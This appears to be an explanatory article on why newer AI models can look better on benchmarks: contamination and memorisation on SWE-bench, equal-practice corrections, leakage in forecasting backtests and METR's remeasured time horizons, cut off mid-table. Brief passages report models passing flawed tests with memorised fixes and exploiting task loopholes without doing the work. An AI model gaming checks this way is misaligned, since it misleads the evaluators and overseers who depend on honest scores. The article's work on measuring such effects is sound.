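ARC Prize now labels both conditions on its leaderboard, but reports of the scores don't always include the labels. The opening of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives only the 99.9%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that people widely compared this with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the other harness.

OpenAI's launch post also notes that its scores are "the maximum at any effort". Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, found that several scores changed after OpenAI published the post. On FrontierMath Tier 4, Astra stayed at 97.6%, while the figure for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Astra's lead went from about 10 points to 20 and then to 15 within about a day, only because the baseline changed. OpenAI said it made the corrections to give its best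 estimate of what available models could do.

One of those changes repeated the o3 problem on a smaller scale. OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a cybersecurity test from 5.5% to 11.5%, then said it might restore the lower score because the higher one came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy. This time the unavailable setting raised the older model's score, which made the new model's improvement look smaller.

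Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents a newer test whose rules set a fixed budget, within which AI systems must prove or disprove 68 mathematical problems that were open as of August 2026.

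## Models released after the test they take

A model released after a benchmark can have an advantage simply because it is newer. Its training data may include the answers, since most benchmarks use questions with known answers, and these tend to reach the internet. This cannot happen with a mathematical problem that was still open when the model's training ended. The model may also have been trained on that type of question, or its makers may have learned from rivals' published results.

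### Answers, practice and rivals' results

Suppose a test asks a model to repair a bug in a public program, and the real repair is on the program's website. A model trained after the repair may simply reproduce it. The developer can check for this by comparing the training data with the test. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a check of 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items. Researchers searched for identical passages, then near-duplicates, then tasks with the same meaning. Exact matching isn't enough because it misses paraphrased questions, as *BAITBENCH* (2026) points out.

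Outsiders usually can't measure how much a model's training data overlaps with a test. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found that most models have no public figures on this overlap. An outsider can instead look for signs of it by giving the model a test item's number to see whether it recites the rest of the item, or by comparing its scores on items from before and after its training.

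A model can also practise a type of question without seeing the test, as Cohere's model did when it trained on Arena match-ups. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a way to do this on a large scale. The researchers ranked training documents by how closely they resembled benchmark questions, taught a small classifier to predict the ranking, and kept the top 10% of the text. A search for copied questions may find nothing in such data. An evaluator can detect this kind of training by asking the same questions in another format, or by giving every model the same practice before the test.

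Developers learn from each other's scores too. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, call benchmarks "stateful", meaning that a method's success depends partly on when it enters and how well it fits the tricks already in use. For example, a late entrant might read that a rival's model gained 5 points by testing its code before submitting it, and train its own model to do the same. This makes the new model better at programming, so the gain is real. But if the late entrant learned only that the grader rejects answers with units, the gain comes from knowing how the test is graded. An evaluator can measure the effect of a published trick by adding it to the old model's prompt or harness and re-running the test. The evaluator can also use new questions of the same kind to detect gains from knowledge that applied only to the old ones.

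### Newer models' lead after equal practice

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) measured how much of newer models' lead comes from training on the kind of task being tested. They tested 56 base models, which are trained to predict text but not tuned for chat, ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. The main tests were MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

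"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" divides the models at November 2023, because developers' technical reports began to mention practices that can prepare models for benchmark tasks around then. For example, Qwen's developers added instructions with answers to the main training text, and Google and Meta chose the data for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by its effect on benchmark scores. Cut-offs of September 2023 and January 2024 gave similar results.

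Newer models also tend to use more computation in training, which raises scores by itself. The researchers estimated each model's training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens and fitted this equation:

**A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε**

Here *A* is accuracy, *C* is training compute, ε is noise, and *r* is the score from guessing, which is 25% on MMLU's four-option questions. Compute makes no difference below a threshold *c*, and above it accuracy rises in proportion to log *C*, at a rate of α. *N* is 1 for models trained after the cut-off and 0 for the others, so the coefficient θ is the newer models' average lead over older models with the same compute. This lead was estimated at 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

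The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Older models improved much more than newer ones, and the newer models' lead disappeared. In a further analysis, the researchers estimated the remaining lead at −0.4 points on MMLU and 0.0 on GSM8K, with standard errors of 0.9 and 3.2 points. The GSM8K result is therefore compatible with a real lead of up to about 6 points.

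They also gave the practice to only some copies of the older models. Those copies beat the unpractised ones by slightly more than newer models had beaten older ones. Giving all the copies the practice removed that gap too.

On MMLU, newer models' lead seems to have come from familiarity with multiple choice and not from memorised answers. Evaluators usually score two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, by checking which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant lead on these tests. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, newer models gained a lead about as large as on MMLU. Scoring MMLU by the probability of each answer removed the lead there, although memorised answers should have helped in both formats.

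Equal practice explained less of the lead on some harder tests:

| Test | Effect of equal practice | Remaining lead |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | Removed nearly all of the lead | At most 0.2 points |
| MuSR (reasoning) | Removed nearly all of the lead | At most 0.2 points |
| BBH (reasoning) | Cut it by 40% | 1.5 points, not significant |
| MATH, hardest level | Cut it by 33% | More than 1 point, significant |
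| MMLU Pro (harder version of MMLU) | Cut it by 19% | 2.4 points, significant |

Poorly matched practice may explain some of the newer models' remaining lead on MMLU Pro. Its questions have ten options, while most of the practice questions had four. When the researchers cut MMLU Pro to four options, the remaining lead fell to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. Newer models also led on GPQA until every model got the same practice, even though GPQA's makers restrict access to the questions to prevent leaks. Restricting access doesn't stop developers from training models on questions in the same format.

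Giving the models equal practice reduced measured progress since November 2023 to one-sixth of its original size. The researchers measured progress as the improvement in the best accuracy available at each level of compute. The models date from 2021 to 2024 and are small by current standards, so the same factor may not apply to today's rates of progress.

### Train-before-test and a version without training data

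The same group has since turned equal practice into a general method. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) fine-tuned 61 open models separately for each of 24 benchmarks to see whether the benchmarks would then rank the models in the same order.

Kendall's τ measures agreement as the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on an average of 76% of model pairs before the practice and 88% after it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

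The practice itself might have created this agreement by making the models more alike. To check, Zhang and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text written in 2025, after all of them were released. Base models' rankings on this text before any practice agreed well with their benchmark rankings after practice, with an average τ of 0.78. This suggests that the practice revealed differences that already existed. For models already tuned to follow instructions, the average τ was only 0.51.

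The method needs practice questions, which many benchmarks don't provide, and some companies make it hard to fine-tune their models. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, tackle the shortage of questions. They use reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a reward. The method has two stages:

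1. The model practises on a single question with a known answer, to learn the format.
2. The model answers each test question 32 times, and every reply that matches the most common answer earns a reward. The correct answers play no part in this stage.

If 20 of the 32 replies to a question are "12", the training favours "12", even if that answer is wrong. The training works only if the model is already right fairly often. On a medical test, a model that skipped the first stage ended up diagnosing appendicitis in 99.93% of its replies.

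Wang and Heckel applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to models that other teams had made from it by further training in mathematics. The tuned models had an average lead of 27 points in published results, but the lead almost vanished after the procedure. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters shows how large the change can be on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems:

| | Published score | After the procedure |
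|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.6% | 40.5% |
| Tuned model | 50.0% | 46.3% |
| Tuned model's lead | 49.4 points | 5.8 points |

A base model's score of 0.6% when tested directly evidently far understates how much mathematics it can do. But the baseline moved in this comparison too, because the published scores came from other papers, while Wang and Heckel measured the later scores themselves and cut off replies at 3,072 tokens. That limit may have lowered the scores of tuned models that reason at length, which would exaggerate how much of their lead disappeared. Even so, the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which had learned from the answers of a much stronger model, kept a consistent lead.

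The second stage uses the test's own questions, so the models might have adapted to those particular questions. Wang and Heckel checked this by training on half of MATH500 and testing on the other half, and scores on the two halves were almost the same. They warn that the method doesn't suit programming, because two correct programs can look completely different, so a majority vote means little. The method therefore can't be used for one of the best-documented cases of an ageing test.

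### SWE-bench Verified, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that software tasks were a key part of how OpenAI decided whether a model had reached the "Medium" risk level for autonomy. A misleading score could therefore affect safety decisions as well as marketing.

Each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified comes from a problem that programmers had already fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and it passes if its changes satisfy tests it isn't given. The fixes were public before the original SWE-bench came out in 2023, so any model trained later could have learned from them, as well as from release notes and discussions of the benchmark.

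*SWE-Bench+* (2024) found tasks in the original SWE-bench whose description or comments already contained the solution. According to *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), this was true of about a third of the successful fixes examined. Such leaks help both old and new models, so they inflate scores without necessarily favouring late entries. *Cross-Context Verification* also cites a study in which models correctly named file paths in the benchmark up to 76% of the time, compared with up to 53% for files outside it. The second figure suggests that models can guess many paths, so only the difference between the figures points to memory.

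In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, faulty tests and memorised solutions. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, and the company concluded that 59.4% of these tasks had serious flaws. For example, one task's hidden tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentioned.

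About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. If they were all impossible and the rest were sound, the highest score a model could reach without memorized answers would be about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. The two problems also reinforce each other, since a model that has memorized the original fix can supply the name `get_annotation` and pass a test that a better programmer would fail.

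OpenAI noticed this with its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the best published score had risen in the previous six months. On one of them, a Django task, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the problem description didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included a statement that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2.

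The company then had GPT-5 question three models about every task for up to 15 turns, trying to draw out details that the questions hadn't supplied. Other models judged the replies, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the strongest cases. All three models had memorised something:

- GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix from a short hint, including a check for a missing password that the hint didn't mention.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the right file and function and quoted a programmer's comment word for word.
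- Gemini 3 Flash recited a problem description and its fix from the task's number alone.

These examples prove that the models were trained on some of the solutions. But OpenAI published no rates for the three models, so the results don't show which benefited most or whether memorization changed their order on the leaderboard.

*BenchChecker* (2026) estimates the size of the effect by removing the tasks that its tool identified as contaminated, which lowered the ten best entries' scores by up to 11.8% of their value. A 10% fall would lower a score of 75% to 67.5%. The losses exceeded 20% on tasks that take a person one to four hours, but stayed below 10% on easier ones. The seven leading entries built on Claude 4 models all lost between 8% and 11%, so the order among them probably changed little. Contamination is a bigger problem when comparing these entries with models that had seen fewer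 of the solutions.

*Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) argues that contamination matters little on SWE-bench, citing the original SWE-bench paper's finding that models did no better on problems with older fixes. That was reasonable evidence in 2023, when some fixes were too recent for the models to have seen. It doesn't apply to current models, because every fix in the benchmark predates their training cutoffs.

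OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, as a remedy. When it questioned models, it found fewer and milder cases of memorisation there, and no model reproduced a complete fix. But OpenAI later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and the company estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

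A score of 80.3% is suspicious if 30% of the tasks are broken. The engineers counted 34.1% of the tasks as broken, including 9.4% that were too easy to pass because their tests checked too little. A model that passed all the sound tasks and all the lenient ones would score 75.3%. The other 5 points must have come from tasks with overly strict tests, missing requirements or misleading instructions. Using the count by OpenAI's software agents, the difference is nearly 4 points. The model could have passed those tasks by guessing well or by remembering the answers. Fresh tasks reduce the chance that a model has seen the answers, but they still need careful checking.

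### Mathematics contests with known dates

Annual contests provide new questions that experts have written and checked, and the questions have known publication dates. MathArena, a leaderboard that ranks models on such contests, therefore shows a warning beside any model released after the contest it took.

The warning means only that a model could have seen the answers. A model released a week after a contest had probably finished training before it. A model without a warning may also have seen the answers, because its name may be an alias that now points to a different version. Even if it hasn't, it may have trained on decades of similar problems, so the release date doesn't show how familiar it is with the format.

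Pooling contests from different years hides which ones took place before a model's release, which is what the warning is meant to show. Wang and Heckel combined the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems because each year has only 30. Qwen2.5-Math came out in September 2024, between the two contests, so its training data could have included the 2024 answers but not the 2025 ones.

Comparing the two years separately is a good test in principle, but with only 30 problems a year the result is very noisy. In an invented example, an old model that predates both contests scores 20% on each. A newer model, released between them, scores 60% on the first and 45% on the second. Its lead falls from 40 points to 25, and since the old model did equally well on both contests, the second wasn't obviously harder. The 15-point drop looks like the benefit of having seen the first contest's answers, but its standard error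 is about 16 points, so chance could easily explain it. With these scores, an evaluator would need about 140 problems from each period for a 15-point difference to be statistically significant.

### When practice is real learning

The main objection to equal practice is that practice can teach a model something useful. A developer that trains a model on 600,000 mathematics problems may well make it better at mathematics. If an evaluator then trains older models on the same problems, those models gain an ability they lacked at release, and the comparison understates progress.

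This objection is weak for MMLU, where changing the format was enough to create or remove the lead. It is stronger for GSM8K, because the practice problems could have taught the older models some mathematics as well as the format. Wang and Heckel's results partly answer the objection. Their base models caught up after seeing only one correct answer, so most of the ability must have been there already. But the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models kept their lead, so some training adds more than familiarity, and the adjustment doesn't erase every real difference.

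Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare the problem to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. The comparison supports giving everyone the same preparation, but it also supports the objection, because altitude training made the athletes fitter.

It seems reasonable to treat the two results as rough limits on the progress of base models per unit of compute. The raw lead is probably too high because it includes familiarity with the test, and the adjusted lead may be too low because it removes some learning. On GSM8K, the range is about 0 to 19 points.

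Training compute is only one measure of progress. Llama 3 8B about matched the older Llama 2 70B with similar training compute, so it improved little on that measure. But it has roughly a ninth of the parameters and is much cheaper to run, which is a large improvement for its users.

Someone choosing a model for immediate use needs the raw score, preferably on new questions. If the newer model is better at multiple choice because it was trained on that format, the user still benefits. The adjusted score is more useful to someone who plans to fine-tune a model, since the newer model's head start may disappear once both have had the same training.

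The adjusted score also matters to anyone assessing what an open model could do after someone else tunes it. In Wang and Heckel's medical test, their procedure raised the score of MedGemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, from 69.4% to 86%. An assessor who relied on the raw score would have underestimated what the model could do after a little cheap training.

Neither score is much use if the model has memorised the answers, because recalling a fix from 2022 doesn't help a customer whose bug is new. Giving older models the same answers would only spoil the test for them too, so the evaluator has to remove the questions the model has memorised or write new ones.

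## Forecasting contests, where later entrants know more

An evaluator can ask about events that haven't happened yet, so that no model can have memorised the answers. The date of each answer then matters, because later entrants have access to more news about the event.

Contests usually mark a forecast with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

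**Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²**

Here *p* is the probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If an event happens, an entrant who said 60% two months before scores 0.16, and one who said 90% five days before scores 0.01.

The second entrant can win without being more skilful. A forecaster who states the correct probability *p* has an expected score of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.24 at 60% and 0.09 at 90%. So if both entrants gave the best possible forecast for their date, the later one would win by 0.15 on average, only because of the extra news. Luck can also produce a gap. According to *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), if two people's forecasts typically differ by 0.1, their average scores over 100 questions must differ by more than 0.02 before luck becomes an implausible explanation.

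Prediction market prices show how much extra time helps a forecaster. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, records these prices on the day forecasts are due and ten days earlier. In *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), the later price scored 0.0767 across 3,175 questions and the earlier one 0.0843, where lower is better. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) estimated that the best models' scores on such questions were improving by 0.015 a year when the models saw the price and by 0.036 when they didn't. At those rates, the models would take between two and a half and six months to improve as much as the market price did with ten more days of news.

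### How ForecastBench compares different questions

*ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a benchmark made up only of questions about future events. A new round every two weeks has 250 "market questions" from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and 250 "dataset questions" generated from data such as share prices. New models keep entering, but the superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, took part only once, in July 2024. GPT-4.5, the best model in October 2025, answered none of the same questions as they did.

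Raw average scores would be a poor guide to who is better, because scores depend mostly on the question. In a test of seven models, *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) attributes 85.2% of the variation in scores to the question and 0.5% to the model. Forecasters who choose their own questions can also improve their averages by avoiding uncertain ones. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that, to protect an average score of 0.09, a forecaster should skip every question whose true probability is between 10% and 90%, even if they know that probability exactly.

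ForecastBench therefore estimates how hard each question was. For dataset questions, it treats every score as the sum of an effect for the question, an effect for the forecaster, and noise. In this invented example, only the old model answered all four questions:

| | A (2024) | B (2024) | C (2026) | D (2026) | Raw average | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.20 | 0.10 | – | – | 0.150 | 0.105 |
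| Old model | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.145 | 0.145 |
| New model | – | – | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.080 | 0.125 |

1. Set the old model's effect to zero. The question effects are then simply its scores, and they show that the 2026 questions were easier by 0.09 on average.
2. Subtract each question's effect from the other forecasters' scores. The superforecasters' effect is −0.04 and the new model's is −0.02.
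3. Add the average question effect, 0.145, to every forecaster's effect.

The new model has by far the best raw average, but the superforecasters have the best adjusted score. Real scores never fit this neatly, so the software finds the effects that best fit all the forecasters' scores.

The method assumes that the old model was equally good in both years, but a frozen model's knowledge goes stale. If stale knowledge had added 0.03 to its scores on C and D, those questions would look harder than they were, and the superforecasters' true lead over the new model would be 0.05 instead of 0.02. ForecastBench limits this problem by leaving models out of the estimate once they are more than a year past their training cutoff.

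For market questions on the main leaderboard, the difficulty is the Brier score of the market price on the due date. This works if a forecaster's edge over the market is the same on easy and hard questions, but Dominus found that when the market's error rises by 0.10, the average forecaster's rises by only about 0.07. Forecasters therefore get too much credit on hard questions, although correcting for this changed the superforecasters' score by only 0.0006.

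### Human and model results in 2026

In March 2026 ForecastBench switched to the Brier Index, which is (1 − √Brier score) × 100. Always answering 50% scores 50, and perfect foresight scores 100. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, report that the change of scale alone moved the projected date at which models would match superforecasters from March to May 2027, because a straight trend on one scale is curved on the other.

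The Forecasting Research Institute announced likely parity much sooner, in July 2026. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems' accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41 for the hypothesis that its accuracy equaled theirs. A high p-value doesn't prove equality, and only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had been resolved by August. The superforecasters were still first overall that month, with an index of 69.3, according to *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, a blog post by Lightning Rod, a company that competes on the leaderboard.

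On market questions alone, the order changed between April and August:

| Market questions | Superforecasters | Best or leading model |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 80.3 | 75.8 |
| August 2026 | 75.6 | 76.6 |

The superforecasters' score fell by 4.7 points between April and August, although they made no new forecasts. Dominus traces the fall to the average difficulty of the question pool, which had risen by 37% and which ForecastBench adds back to everyone's score. Comparing the April human score with the August model score would put the humans 3.7 points ahead, but on the August scale they were 1 point behind.

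Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that improving AI systems are being compared with a human baseline fixed in 2024. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the superforecasters had to answer many questions in little time and without teams, and that developers now know the templates behind the dataset questions. The difficulty adjustment can't remove the advantage of knowing the templates, because a model that has practised on them just looks more skilful. These objections are sound, although the company has a commercial interest. The institute itself warns that its extrapolation becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

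A contest on the forecasting site Metaculus avoids the extrapolation by giving people and bots the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. The 2026 result is better evidence of near-parity than the ForecastBench result, although the four best individual forecasters were human.

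### Leaks in tests on past events

Waiting for events to happen takes months, so researchers often run a *backtest*, in which a model answers questions about past events as if it were at an earlier date. Every model in a backtest is a late entry, because the events have already happened. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways the outcome can leak to the model.

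The choice of questions can give away the answer. If a test contains only questions resolved by January 2024, it can include "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" only if the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another could be answered this way without forecasting. In a third dataset, built from news reports, simple classifiers could get more than 80% right by exploiting shortcuts in the questions.

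Search engines can reveal later information too, even with a date limit. One search returned a page dated January 2024 that mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize announced that October. Search engines also use current knowledge to rank pages, even if the pages are old. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 gave prominent results about the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic.

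A model's training data may also include events after its official cutoff. GPT-4o responded that it had no knowledge of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in November 2023, after its stated cutoff, but gave the date when the prompt listed its cutoff as November. The date might have been a guess, since newspapers in October had discussed a possible visit.

Paleka and colleagues concede that they have no proof that fixing these flaws would lower the published results. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) gives a way to calculate the possible size of the effect. If leaked information moves a forecast a share *w* of the way towards the true outcome, the Brier score falls by a share *w*(2 − *w*). Suppose a forecaster without leaked information gives 60% to an event that then happens, which scores 0.16. A leak that moves the forecast halfway to certainty makes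 it 80%, which scores 0.04, a reduction of three quarters. If this happened on a tenth of a test's questions, and every forecast would have scored 0.16 without the leak, the average score would improve by 0.012. For comparison, superforecasters led the best models on ForecastBench by 0.017 in early 2026.

Careful filtering reduces leaks but doesn't eliminate them. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) tested a forecasting agent on ForecastBench questions from autumn 2025, using date limits, blocked websites and a second model that discarded suspicious search results. In an audit of half the questions, another model flagged 1.5% of the results that got through, but the flagged results affected 14 of the 76 questions for which the agent had searched the web. The agent beat Cassi's earlier live entry by 2.4 index points, and the audit doesn't show whether the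 leaks contributed to that lead.

### The market price as a baseline

A market price is a convenient baseline because there is one for every date, but traders keep improving it. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested ten models on 150 markets from the exchange Kalshi, at five points in each market's life. The models could search the web but couldn't see the price. Just after the markets opened, four models beat the price, and the Brier score of the best, Claude Opus 4.5, was 17% lower than the market's. Just before the markets closed, none did, and Claude's score was 83% higher than the market's. These figures have no confidence intervals, but the pattern is similar for nearly all the models.

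Comparing a model's forecast with a later market price would be unfair, so *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compares models that rely on their training with the market price at their training cutoff. Even then, the models' average forecast had about twice the market's Brier score (lower is better). Later information therefore wasn't the only reason for the market's lead.

The market price can also come to reflect the AI forecasts it is used to evaluate. In a hypothetical example, a model gives 70% to an event that happens, while the market price is 50%. The model's Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.09, and the market's is 0.25. Two years later, traders use such models themselves. On a similar question, the model again gives 70% and the event happens, but the traders have moved the price to 65%, which scores 0.12. The model's lead has fallen from 0.16 to 0.03, although its forecast is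 as good as before.

### Whether a model adds anything to the price

Models that enter ForecastBench's main leaderboard can see a market price from ten days before the deadline. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 mostly copied this price. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices, and 26 of 122 matched exactly.

The benchmark's own test models do much better on market questions when they see the market price. Dominus reports that their median index was 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored about 70.9, so on average the models' own reasoning lowered their scores.

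Dominus also found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market and that none did significantly better after correcting for the number of tests. The article describes this as losing to the price the entrants were shown, but the calculation uses the price on the due date, which reflects ten more days of news and so gives the market an information advantage. Against the older price, 204 of 273 leaderboard entries still did no better than they would have by copying it.

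A forecast can score worse than the market price and still add information to it. Suppose the price gives 60% to an event that happens and 10% to one that doesn't, while a model gives 90% and 50%. The price's average Brier score (lower is better) is 0.085 and the model's is 0.13, but the average of their forecasts, 75% and 30%, scores 0.076. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) found the same pattern on heavily traded markets, where its system scored worse than the price but the two combined scored better than the price alone.

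General models seem to add much less. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) combined market prices with forecasts from 25 ForecastBench rounds. Adding a model's forecast raised the probability assigned to the actual outcome by a relative 0.1% or so, with no improvement over two years. Adding superforecasters' forecasts raised it by about 9%, but only one round had human data. These model results come from the benchmark's standard runs. Systems with their own research tools did somewhat better, though the paper calls that evidence fragile.

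### Corrections for late entrants

The most reliable correction is to give all entrants the same questions and deadline, then compare their scores question by question. This removes differences in difficulty, so they don't have to be estimated. The only assumption is that all entrants had access to the same news.

If entrants answered the same question on different dates, the adjustment needs a separate effect for each date, because a single effect for the question would treat them as equally well informed. The market price can supply these effects. Suppose the price in the opening example was 55% two months before the event and 85% five days before, for scores of 0.2025 and 0.0225. The early entrant's 0.16 beat the market by 0.0425, while the late entrant's 0.01 beat it by only 0.0125, which suggests that the early entrant did better.

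Subtracting the market price's score assumes that the market is equally hard to beat on both dates. The results from Kalshi suggest that it is easier to beat early on, so this correction probably favors early entrants. It is still much fairer than comparing raw scores, at least where enough people trade for the price to be informative.

Backtests need a different correction from the mathematics contests, because comparing scores from before and after a model's training cutoff can't identify leaks by itself. Zhang and Stadie point out that a model legitimately knows more about the period around its cutoff than about later months. Four of five leading models failed a check of this kind even though all the questions were resolved after their cutoffs, so they couldn't have memorised any outcome.

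Zhang and Stadie propose two alternatives. One tests for a sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff. It assumes that legitimate knowledge fades gradually while memorised outcomes stop abruptly, and measures leakage only near that date. The other subtracts the change in a second model's scores over the same period. The second model must not have seen any of the outcomes, and its performance must change over time in the same way as the tested model's would without leakage. If the second model is too weak to benefit from recent knowledge, the method overstates the leakage. In five models whose scores had looked suspicious, Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage at the cutoffs they tested, though they could have missed small leaks.

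## METR's time horizons and the measured speed of progress

Remeasuring old models can change the apparent speed of progress. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, charts how the length of tasks that AI systems can complete has grown since 2019. This growth rate, one of the best known in AI, changed in January 2026 when old models were remeasured.

### How METR turns test results into minutes

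METR's measure is the *50% time horizon*. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, define it as the time people typically take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. The time is a measure of difficulty, and the model itself usually works several times faster. METR estimates it and the growth rate in four steps:

1. People with experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity do each task against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. If it has no usable times, it substitutes an estimate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, put the share of such tasks at 29%.
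2. The model attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task, and finds the length at which the chance is 50%.
4. METR plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates, on a scale where every doubling has the same height, and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time.

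METR's Barry (2026), in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, gives the formula for the curve:

**P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln *h* − ln *t*)))**

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula resembles the one behind the Arena's ratings, with a task in place of the opposing model. If *h* is 60 minutes and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a 15-minute task, 50% for a one-hour task and 20% for a four-hour task. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β), or 15 minutes in this case.

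A 50% chance of success is an average across tasks, and a model's chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then a little over two hours. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

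In March 2025 Kwa and colleagues estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at around 50 minutes. They found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that growth might have sped up in 2024.

### New tasks in January 2026

In January 2026 METR replaced version 1 of its test with version 1.1. It added 73 tasks and removed 15, which raised the total from 170 to 228, and revised the definition or human completion time of 53 others. About 102 of the 228 tasks were unchanged. Most of the removed or revised tasks had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring, or loopholes that let a model pass without doing the work. METR also switched from its own harness, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source one from the UK's AI Security Institute.

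METR re-estimated time horizons for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the other 19 were no longer publicly available. Others, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, would have needed large changes to the software that lets a model use tools. METR also left out models that were far behind the best when they were released, because they were unlikely to affect the trend.

METR lists these horizons, in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets:

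| Model | Version 1 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 1106 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
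| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

From version 1 to version 1.1, the time horizons of both old models fell and those of all five newer models rose. In version 1, the November 2023 GPT-4 had a horizon 57% longer than the March 2023 GPT-4. In version 1.1 the two horizons are almost equal, so most of the apparent progress over those eight months disappeared.

These revisions steepened the recent part of the trend:

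| Period of the trend | Doubling time, version 1 | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
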